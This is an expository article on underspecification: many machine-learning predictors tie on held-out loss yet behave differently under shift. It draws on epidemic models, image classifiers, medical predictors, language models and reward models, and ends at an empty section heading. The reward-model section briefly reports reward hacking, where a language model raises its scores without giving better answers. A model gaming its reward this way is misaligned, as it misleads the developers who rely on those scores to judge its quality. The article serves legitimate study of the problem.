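# Choosing among predictors that tie on training loss

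## Why a low loss does not single out one predictor

In supervised machine learning, a program uses examples to build a predictor, which is a function that maps an input to an output. The input may be a photograph, a patient's record or the start of a sentence, and the output may be a label, a probability or the next word. People who build predictors mostly judge them by their average error on examples and keep the candidate with the lowest. Often, however, a great many candidates have almost the same average error. They can still give different answers for a particular patient, and they can behave very differently in conditions unlike those in which the data arose, so the builder cannot choose among them by average error alone.

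### Risk, loss and the near-optimal set

A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a numerical forecast, it is usually the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The risk of a predictor f, written R(f), is its average penalty over the whole distribution the data come from. Builders have only a sample from that distribution, so they can't compute the risk exactly and instead use two estimates. Training loss is the average penalty on the examples used to fit the predictor. It is usually lower than the risk, because fitting selects a predictor for its small penalty on those same examples. Validation loss is the average penalty on examples from the same distribution that the builder held back from training. It is a fair estimate of risk as long as the builder doesn't check it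 too often while choosing a predictor.

A training procedure searches within a model class F, for instance all linear equations in five variables, or all settings of the weights in a neural network of a given shape. The near-optimal set contains every predictor in the class whose risk is within a tolerance ε of the best:

near-optimal set = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }, where R_min is the lowest risk of any predictor in F.

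If the best classifier in F has an error rate of 8% and ε is half a percentage point, the set contains every classifier in F with an error rate of up to 8.5%. At ε = 0 it contains only the exact minimisers, and there may be more than one. A builder has to choose ε, partly based on how precisely a finite validation sample can measure risk.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a systematic review of 80 papers, lists several names for this set, including "Rashomon set", "set of good models" and "ε-level set". It also loosens the definition to allow several measures, each with its own threshold, and counts two predictors as indistinguishable only if they are close on all of them. Most of the work it reviews uses loss alone.

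### A worked example: the first weeks of an epidemic

Ties do not require a large or obscure model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with the SIR model of epidemics, which has two adjustable numbers. The model divides a population into people who are susceptible, people who are infected, and people who have recovered or died. Write s for the susceptible share and i for the infected share. Then

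ds/dt = −β·s·i

di/dt = β·s·i − i/D

where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average length of an infection. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·i. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. In these weeks the case counts depend on β and D almost entirely through that one difference, and many pairs of values share it.

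The growth rate is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 per day with β = 1.2 and D = 1, and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day with β = 0.3 and D = 10. In both cases infections double about every three and a half days.

What happens later depends on the product βD, the basic reproduction number, which is the number of people one case infects while everybody else is still susceptible. Infections stop rising when β·s = 1/D, that is, when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating from s = 1 and i = 0 gives i = 1 − s + ln(s)/(βD), and substituting s = 1/(βD) gives the height of the peak:

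peak infected share = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives the same expression, along with an equation for the share of people whom the disease eventually reaches. For the two pairs of values the results are far apart:

| | β = 1.2, D = 1 | β = 0.3, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Basic reproduction number βD | 1.2 | 3 |
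| Peak infected share | 1.5% | 30% |
| Share ever infected | 31% | 94% |

In a city of a million people, this is the difference between 15,000 and 300,000 people infected at the same time.

The two curves differ slightly from the start, because the susceptible share begins to shrink at once and shrinks faster in the first case. If one person in a million is infected on the first day, then after about five weeks, with one in a thousand infected, the two forecasts differ by only about 3%. Real case counts are rarely that accurate. Holding back some of the days as a validation sample would not help much, because those days come from the same early stretch, where both curves fit.

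Epidemiologists call this a problem of practical identifiability, which is whether data of realistic quality can pin down a model's parameters. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the problem theoretically and concludes that inferring the parameters from noisy observations well before the peak is problematic. Later observations do break the tie. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) reports that by the time an outbreak peaks, the data have made the true values of the peak's height, its timing and the initial growth rate more than 20 times as probable, on average, as they were beforehand. But by then it is too late to forecast the peak's height. Clinical observations can help sooner. A doctor who has watched a few dozen patients stay infectious for more than a week can rule out D = 1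 without any further case counts.

### Three kinds of tie

The epidemic model has two parameters and could have hundreds of data points, so its tie comes from where the data lie rather than from a shortage of data. Neural networks, by contrast, commonly have more adjustable weights than training examples, which produces exact ties on training loss. For a linear predictor, for example, fitting n examples perfectly means solving n equations, and if there are more than n weights and any solution exists, infinitely many do.

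Suppose the predictor is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and outcome 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give a training loss of zero. On a new input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 they predict 6, 4 and 2.

If x₁ and x₂ vary separately in the population, a handful of held-out examples will break such a tie by showing which weights are wrong. The tie on training loss was then only a sign of too little data. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the population, all three predictors have exactly the same risk, and even a million held-out examples would not distinguish them. Their predictions will differ only when someone applies them to data where x₁ and x₂ differ.

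Ties on held-out loss, exact or within ε, define the near-optimal set. They are much more troublesome than ties on training loss alone, because the usual check on a predictor has already failed to separate the candidates. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, reports that these ties become more common as predictors become more accurate, although one might expect there to be fewer ways of being nearly right than of being roughly right. The gains of the preceding decade in image recognition and language processing came from searching ever larger model classes, and the most successful models were networks with more parameters than the data could determine. The resulting predictors often relied on features of an image that people cannot see or would treat as secondary.

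Many settings of a network's weights can express the same function, and when they tie on training loss there is no need to choose between them. Phuong (2021), in *Underspecification in deep learning*, distinguishes this from the case where many different functions fit the same data. Equivalent weights are easiest to see in networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by 5 makes its output 5 times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 cancels the change. Renumbering the units in a layer, with each unit keeping its own connections, also leaves the network's function unchanged. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, start from these two transformations to study how redundant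 such a network's weights are.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, calculate how much redundancy comes from reordering and rescaling hidden units. A layer of d units has d! orderings (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), and each hidden unit adds one free scaling factor. A network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and a single output has 1,201 parameters. Scaling accounts for 100 of them, leaving 1,101 that can affect the function, and each function appears in 100! arrangements, a number with 158 digits. Deng and colleagues also prove that, within a broad class of smooth transformations, only rescaling and reordering leave the function unchanged across the whole space of weights. Particular networks can have more redundancy, for example when a unit outputs zero for every input and its outgoing weights can therefore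 take any value.

Two networks that differ only in these ways give the same output for every input, in training and in deployment, so it makes no difference which one a builder keeps. Because two sets of weights can be far apart and still be the same predictor, the number of distinct weight settings is a poor measure of how much real choice there is. Comparing tied predictors therefore requires comparing their outputs.

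### Underspecification and structural conflict

D'Amour, Heller and their colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where there is a real choice among predictors but the procedure gives no basis for making it. In the 2022 journal version, they define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and call it underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. A pipeline may well be able to return a predictor that meets all the practitioners' requirements, but whether it does so on a given run can depend on the random numbers that set the initial weights, the order of the examples, or the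 hardware.

A predictor can also fail in use because the wrong behaviour lowers the training loss. D'Amour and his colleagues treat this structural conflict as a separate problem and illustrate it with photographs of skin lesions. Doctors often mark suspicious lesions with surgical ink, so ink is correlated with cancer in clinical photographs. A classifier that uses the ink will therefore have a lower loss than one that uses the lesion alone, even on held-out photographs, since these come from the same clinics. But the cue is missing from photographs of unmarked moles. The classifier that people want is outside the near-optimal set, so searching within the set cannot find it.

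Suppose the appearance of the lesion already carries all the information the ink would add. A classifier that ignores ink can then do as well on held-out photographs as one that uses it. Both are in the near-optimal set, so the pipeline may return either, and any resulting failure is due to underspecification.

The distinction matters because it affects how much the loss must rise to meet a further requirement. Under structural conflict, the builder has to change the data or the objective, for instance by cropping out the ink, and accept a higher loss on the original kind of photograph. Under underspecification, adding the requirement raises the risk by at most ε, because one of the tied predictors already satisfies it. One way to find out which situation holds is to train again with the requirement built in and check the validation loss. If the loss stays level, the original set already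 contained a suitable predictor. If it rises, there may be a conflict, or the new training run may only have searched badly.

The boundary between a tie and a conflict also depends on the tolerance ε, which is how much accuracy the builder is willing to give up. If the best classifier that uses the ink errs on 8% of photographs and the best one that ignores it errs on 10%, the same photographs give a conflict at ε = 0.5 percentage points and a tie at ε = 2.

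### From the Rashomon effect to three proposals

In an essay on the "two cultures" of statistical modelling, Breiman (2001) called the existence of many good models the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. His simplest example was a regression that uses five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 such subsets, and generally many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest, on the training data or on a test set. He gave three equations that might tie in this way, with largely different variables in each, and observed that each would lead to a different conclusion about which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random initial weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

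Breiman criticized the habit of fitting a simple model and then treating it as an account of how nature produced the data. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restates his argument that analysts who face many equally good models cannot determine which of them generated the data. Breiman suggested averaging a large number of competing models as one possible fix. In his 2021 comment, D'Amour accepts that averaging makes predictions more stable and often more accurate, but he doubts that it solves the underlying problem, because averaging contradictory causal models that all fit the data rarely gives the right answer. The epidemic curves illustrate this in a small way, since averaging their peaks of 1.5% and 30% gives a forecast of about 16%, which neither pair of values supports.

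The 2020 study extended Breiman's observation to large working systems, where changing only the random seed altered behaviour that mattered in practice. It ended with three proposals. The first is to map the near-optimal set and treat the spread of its members' predictions as a measure of uncertainty, so that a planner would see both epidemic curves and know that the early data support either. The second is to stress-test the members for behaviour that the application requires but ordinary validation does not measure, such as accuracy on photographs from a new type of camera. The third is to select among the members by criteria other than validation loss, as a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can choose between the two curves. D'Amour and Heller add that this work will usually need repeating, because the requirements and the conditions of use keep changing.

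## How differently tied predictors behave

Researchers can find the ties in the SIR model by hand. They can't do this for a neural network with millions of weights, so the evidence about large systems comes from training the same system many times and comparing the results.

### Testing for underspecification by retraining

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes a protocol that works for almost any training pipeline. The experimenter retrains the predictor several times on the same data, each time changing only something that should not matter. Usually this is the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, but it may also be a minor design choice, such as which of several similar components a network uses. The experimenter then checks that the resulting predictors have nearly the same accuracy on held-out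 data, which places them all in the near-optimal set.

Each predictor then undergoes one or more stress tests. Some use data from a changed distribution, such as photographs from a camera not used for the training data. Some divide ordinary test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and measure accuracy in each. Others alter an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as by replacing "a man" with "a woman" in a sentence, and check whether the output changes.

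The sign of underspecification is that tied predictors score differently on a stress test. A low average score is not enough to show it. If 50 predictors all fall from 76% to 20%, the pipeline produces that weakness reliably, and a structural conflict may be the cause. D'Amour and his colleagues compare the spread in stress-test scores with the spread in held-out accuracy, or with the gaps between published systems of different design. They also check whether held-out accuracy predicts the stress-test scores, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings of the predictors match, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. If held-out accuracy does predict the scores, the predictors were not really tied, and the tolerance ε was too wide. Lastly, they check whether the differences are systematic, because equally good predictors will score differently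 by chance on a stress test with few examples.

Changing only the seed explores a small part of the near-optimal set, so predictors in that set may behave differently even when scores vary little across seeds. A wide spread of scores does show that the pipeline does not fully determine the predictor's behaviour.

### Image classifiers

The largest vision experiment used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. D'Amour and his colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, with different seeds. They also took BiT, a much larger network that its developers had already trained on a bigger image collection, and fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) on ImageNet 30 times. These 30 copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the fine-tuning seed and the initial values of the new last layer.

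One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies artificial corruptions such as pixelation or blur to the ImageNet test photographs, and the results below use the strongest setting of each corruption. The other, ObjectNet, consists of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
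|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores vary more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies are about 11 percentage points apart, although they differ only in their seed. The spread depends heavily on the test, and for changes in brightness it is only about three times the spread on ordinary images.

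Held-out accuracy was little help in predicting which copies would do well on the corruptions. Every correlation between the two had a 95% confidence interval that included zero, but with only 30 or 50 networks those intervals are wide, so a modest relation could have been missed. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with an interval that also included zero, and 0.47 for BiT, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71. So the BiT copies were not perfectly tied, and a builder who kept the one with the best held-out accuracy would have gained a little on ObjectNet too.

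The ObjectNet differences are small in absolute terms, so D'Amour and his colleagues tested whether they could be due to chance by calculating how much the accuracies would vary if errors fell at random among the copies. For ordinary ImageNet photographs, the variation was consistent with chance (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT), as expected of tied predictors. For ObjectNet, it was much larger than chance would produce (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT).

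Tied predictors also disagree about individual cases when the test data resembles the training data. On average, two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test photographs, even though their overall accuracies typically differed by a fraction of a percentage point. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on about 51% of the photographs. The BiT copies disagreed on 6% of the ordinary photographs and 25% of those in ObjectNet.

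Disagreement of this kind can be more serious when each prediction is a whole sequence. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts that cover many future time points. The usual loss averages the errors over all forecasts and all time points, so it limits the total error but not where the error falls. If two forecasters each have a mean squared error of at most L over T forecasts of H steps, their predictions at any single point can differ by up to 2√(T·H·L). For one 24-hour forecast with hourly steps and L = 1, that is 2√24, or nearly 10, compared with a typical error of about 1.

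This worst case occurs only if the model class is flexible enough. But Albini and colleagues compared 19 neural forecasting designs on 11 public datasets and found that near-optimal models often disagreed even about whether a quantity would rise or fall. Different designs probably differ more than copies of one design with different seeds, so this experiment covers a broader part of the near-optimal set than the image experiment.

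### Medical predictors

Such results also occur without neural networks. A polygenic risk score is a linear formula that adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Many variants nearly always occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them affects the trait, so researchers group them into clusters and keep one representative of each. D'Amour and his colleagues used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different set of representatives.

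All 1,000 predictors performed about equally well on held-out British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20). The standard rule for picking representatives did slightly better than random picking on the British group and no better on the other. As with two inputs that are always equal, a variant that has no effect on eye pressure can predict it as well as one that does, but only while the two occur together. They may occur together less often in another population.

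One experiment used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. Clinics use many kinds of camera, so the network has to work on images from cameras absent from its training data. D'Amour and his colleagues fine-tuned the network ten times with different initial weights and tested the copies on images from one such camera. The copies varied more on these images than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007).

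Two of the copies also differed in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Their calibration was nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on the new camera. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed probability could therefore refer different patients depending on which copy it installed. The evidence comes from only ten copies and 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, although the significance test accounts for the difference in sample size.

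The evidence from a classifier of skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. But when D'Amour and his colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance would produce, only one of the four types they report stood out (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time. They describe these figures as exploratory.

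Their last medical case was a system that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The records covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 predictors, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next. On a measure of how well they found true cases without raising false alarms, the 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6, a looser tie than in the image experiment.

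Hospital records reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's body. Doctors usually order the blood test for kidney function in the morning, as part of a broad panel. They order extra tests at other hours for patients who worry them, so the time of a test is a clue to how worried the doctor was, but it would not be the same clue in a hospital with a different routine. To see how much the predictors depended on hospital routine, the researchers shifted every patient's record by a fixed number of hours. In a second version, they also removed blood results with no direct bearing on the diagnosis.

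Performance fell and became more varied, especially with both changes. In two predictors with the same type of unit but different seeds, the shift moved one's risk estimates much more than the other's, and it pushed estimates across the alert threshold mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a predictor trained without any time stamps had the same held-out performance, which suggests that the dependence on timing was avoidable and makes this a tie by the retraining test for structural conflict.

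### Language models with different seeds

D'Amour and his colleagues applied the protocol to BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters that was in wide use at the time. Builders pretrain a language model on a large body of text and then often fine-tune it for a particular task. The researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 predictors per task.

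One study tested predictors on a task that scores how similar two sentences are. It scored "a doctor is walking" against "a man is walking" and against "a woman is walking", repeated this for many professions, and correlated the gap between the two scores with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the predictors, so some relied on gender far more than others. Their accuracy on the task fell in a narrow range and was barely related to this reliance (rank correlation 0.21). In a task of working out what a pronoun refers to, predictors from the same pretraining run tended to behave alike, so part of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

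On a separate test for social stereotypes, the overall scores of the five pretrained versions spanned 3.35 points. The top six models on the test's public leaderboard spanned a smaller range, even though they differed in size, design and training data.

#### What the loss leaves open in predicting text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and two models can have the same loss while giving quite different probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the first is correct in each of two sentences. Model A gives it a probability of 0.8 in the first sentence and 0.2 in the second, and model B does the opposite. Their average losses are identical, but in each sentence they give the higher probability to different words.

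Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured such differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(word) · log( p(word) / q(word) )

p and q are the two models' probabilities, and the sum runs over all words. The measure is zero when the models agree exactly, and 0.83 for models A and B in either sentence. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of models trained from five seeds, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models belong to Pythia, a public family of language models that includes repeated training runs and copies saved at many stages of training.

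For about the first 16 training steps, the copies all gave nearly equal probability to every word. Up to step 256 they became much more similar because they were all learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use the surrounding text, and they diverged sharply even though their losses kept falling. After that they slowly became more similar again, faster in the larger models. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

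At the end of training, the copies agreed best on frequent words and function words such as "the" or "of". They differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They differed more on rare words after training than before. An average loss can hide this because frequent words make up much of any text. The measurements covered only 4,662 tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly ordinary English text. But Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair.

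#### What happens after fine-tuning

Pretrained models are often trained further, so the differences that matter may appear after that training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. Each had six layers, a width of 128 and roughly 1.5 million weights.

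The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identified each city by a code and never gave its coordinates, so a model had to work out the map from the relations between cities. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning question were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test questions mixed the two regions, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

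The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, a 7.2-fold difference. That ratio can mislead, because guessing scores 0.06. Yang and Park treat accuracy up to 0.205 as no evidence of generalisation, and 216 of the 278 models fell in that range. Only 15 reached 0.30. The 7.2-fold difference therefore reflects a few successes among many failures more than a smooth spread.

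Models with a lower pretraining loss did somewhat better on average (r = −0.41). But the 27 models with the lowest losses included only two of the 15 good ones, about as many as a random draw would give. To compare models with more closely matched losses, Yang and Park also fine-tuned each of 266 models from the point where it first reached a held-out loss of 0.960 ± 0.005. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

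The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models with ten seeds each, the choice of pretrained model accounted for 74% of the variance in the results. When they recombined initial weights and data orders across ten runs, they found that a good result depended on the particular pairing rather than on either one alone.

The successful models differed from the others in how they represented the cities internally. In a separate version of the set-up, supplying the true coordinates inside a model raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90, while supplying shuffled coordinates changed nothing. Training two poor models to imitate the internal activity of a good one raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate its outputs on the pretraining text left them at about 0.07, although their predictions on that text became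 more like the good model's. Comparing the outputs of two tied models on familiar data can therefore miss a difference that appears only when someone adapts them.

Yang and Park also tested ten public seeds each of two larger Pythia models. The models learned where fictional people lived and which country each city was in, then had to combine the two facts for people they had never seen in such a question. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million, with chance at 0.05. The seeds varied much less than in the city models. Their ranking also depended on the fine-tuning method. One 410-million-parameter seed scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning but 0.48, the best of the ten, under a method that limits changes to the internal representation.

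#### Larger models

Evidence becomes scarce as models grow, mainly because repeating training runs takes so much compute. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that its experiments with 3-billion-parameter models used about 1.07 trillion tokens, too many to repeat every run. The paper did repeat its most important comparison with three seeds, testing whether a short period of training on artificial strings improves a model that later trains on ordinary text. The effect kept its direction and approximate size overall, but for recall of exact wording, the early training helped with two seeds and slightly hurt with the third.

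Smaller studies also suggest that many properties are fairly stable across runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of only about 0.008. Changing just the initial weights or just the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared three fine-tuning seeds and found moderate variation in measures of cognitive bias and slightly less in scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that earlier work on the repeated Pythia runs found broadly stable training with a few outliers.

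These results don't rule out large differences in behaviour that nobody measured, but they do suggest that the wide spread among the city models is not typical of every task. Fehlauer and colleagues saw faster reconvergence in larger models, which gives some reason to expect seeds to matter less as models grow, but their largest model was tiny compared with the systems companies now deploy.

### Reward models with equal accuracy

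Developers use some predictors to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's preferences to score a language model's answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the same order as people. Two reward models with equal accuracy can have very different effects on the language model they train.

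Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that equally accurate reward models can differ in how well they train a language model, because accuracy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a language model is equally likely to give a good answer or a bad one. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly, but the variance of the scores is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, so the second gives the language model hardly any signal about what to change.

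Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so in the example, where the variance is 1,600 times smaller, the bound is about 12 times higher. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also changes the variance, so their experiments first put every reward model on the same scale.

They trained five reward models for a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A larger, high-quality reward model stood in for human judgement. Three of the five had almost the same accuracy on a public set of answer pairs:

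| Share of training prompts with the language model's own answers | Accuracy on public pairs | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |

The reward model with the highest accuracy on the public pairs had the lowest accuracy on the answers it would have to score, and also the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on public pairs but not on the language model's own answers worked poorly for training. They tended to cause reward hacking, in which the language model earns higher scores without giving better answers.

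Those three models also differ in accuracy on the language model's own answers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of variance. A cleaner test used the stand-in for human judgement as the reward model, with its scores compressed but every ranking unchanged. This reward model had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111, and it improved the language model significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models. The experiment does not show how much reward models from a single pipeline vary, because these models differed in their training data or by construction rather than by seed.

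Whether such a tie matters also depends on how the reward model is used. If a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the ranking counts, so every perfectly accurate reward model is equally good. But when Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models by reinforcement learning, the best reward model depended on the language model.

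### When accuracy under shift follows held-out accuracy

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the main evidence against worrying about ties. It evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on ordinary held-out data and on data from a changed distribution. For many kinds of shift, held-out accuracy predicted accuracy on the new data almost perfectly. Accuracy on the new data was usually lower, but by a predictable amount.

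The models lay close to a straight line when their accuracies were plotted on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The share of variation that the line explained, R², was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on the small-image collection CIFAR-10 and tested on a fresh version of it. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on a similar re-creation, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

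Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when this happens. Imagine two classes of data as round, bell-shaped clouds in a space with many dimensions. In the new conditions, the distance between the clouds is multiplied by α and their width by γ, and their centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier, with Φ⁻¹ standing for the probit conversion,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

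If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%, and one with 90% falls to about 81.5%. Any two classifiers tied at 95% remain tied. The approximation works because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the direction any particular classifier uses, so the movement hardly affects that classifier.

The theory also predicts when the line should fail. If someone chooses the direction of the shift based on a particular classifier, as D'Amour and his colleagues did in a theoretical example, that classifier can lose accuracy while others that were equally accurate do not. The line can also fail when the data vary more in some directions than in others and the shift does not preserve those proportions. Adding equal random noise in all directions to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same pattern of variation as the images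 gave 0.93.

Some practical shifts also showed no clear linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data. Camelyon17 contains tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread, and its stress test uses images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained after averaging each type of model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone don't explain it. Part of it may come from the test set, where many images come from the same slide, so there are fewer independent cases than images.

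Tied models can differ noticeably even when thousands of models fit the line closely. R² measures scatter relative to the spread across all the models, which in these plots range from poor to excellent. If their accuracies on the new data have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale and R² is 0.995, the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √0.005, or 0.042. That is about 1.2 percentage points for models near 80% accuracy. Some of this scatter would be sampling error in the tests, and the rest would be real differences that held-out accuracy cannot predict.

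In the earlier image experiment, BiT scored an average of 36 percentage points higher than ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs, while the standard deviation among ResNet-50 copies was 2.4 points. A builder who can switch to a generally better model will usually gain far more than one who tries different random seeds. But once someone has settled on a model and trained several copies, held-out accuracy can't help them choose among the copies, and the line doesn't explain the remaining differences.

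Higher held-out accuracy can also go with lower accuracy under shift. If relying on surgical ink improves a skin-lesion classifier's loss by less than ε, classifiers that rely on it can still tie with those that don't. Choosing the one with the lowest validation loss would then tend to select the worst for unmarked moles. Where held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift are unrelated, the same rule would amount to a random choice. A builder cannot tell which case applies from held-out data alone and needs at least some labelled examples from the new conditions.

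## Deciding when two predictors are tied

Whether two predictors count as tied depends on the tolerance ε, which the data do not determine. A builder who sets ε at one percentage point for a classifier that will be used on 100,000 patients accepts up to 1,000 extra errors to have more predictors to choose from. A statistical test can show whether a measured difference is likely to be real, but the builder still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

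### What the tolerance changes

A small change in the tolerance ε can greatly change the size of the near-optimal set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) counts the different ways near-optimal classifiers can label N records. Under the paper's assumptions, this count grows roughly as B(ε)^N for large N. The base B is 1 at ε = 0 and reaches 2 when ε is large enough to allow every possible labelling. With 1,000 records, raising B from 1.05 to 1.10 raises the estimated count from a 22-digit number to a 42-digit one.

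If ε is too small, the set may contain little more than near-copies of the best predictor, and if it is too large, the set includes poor predictors, whose disagreements are mostly noise. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, used near-optimal decision trees to decide which examples people should label next. On one noisy dataset, test accuracy rose as ε grew to 0.016 and then fell. They chose the best value using the test data, so the accuracy at that value is probably slightly too high. They suggest holding back part of the training data to choose ε, or preferring a slightly larger value when labels are too scarce for that. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) also found that an intermediate tolerance worked best for selecting forecasts to support decisions. Each of these values suits one purpose, so neither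 would be a sensible default for a different one, such as a medical classifier.

### Absolute and relative tolerances

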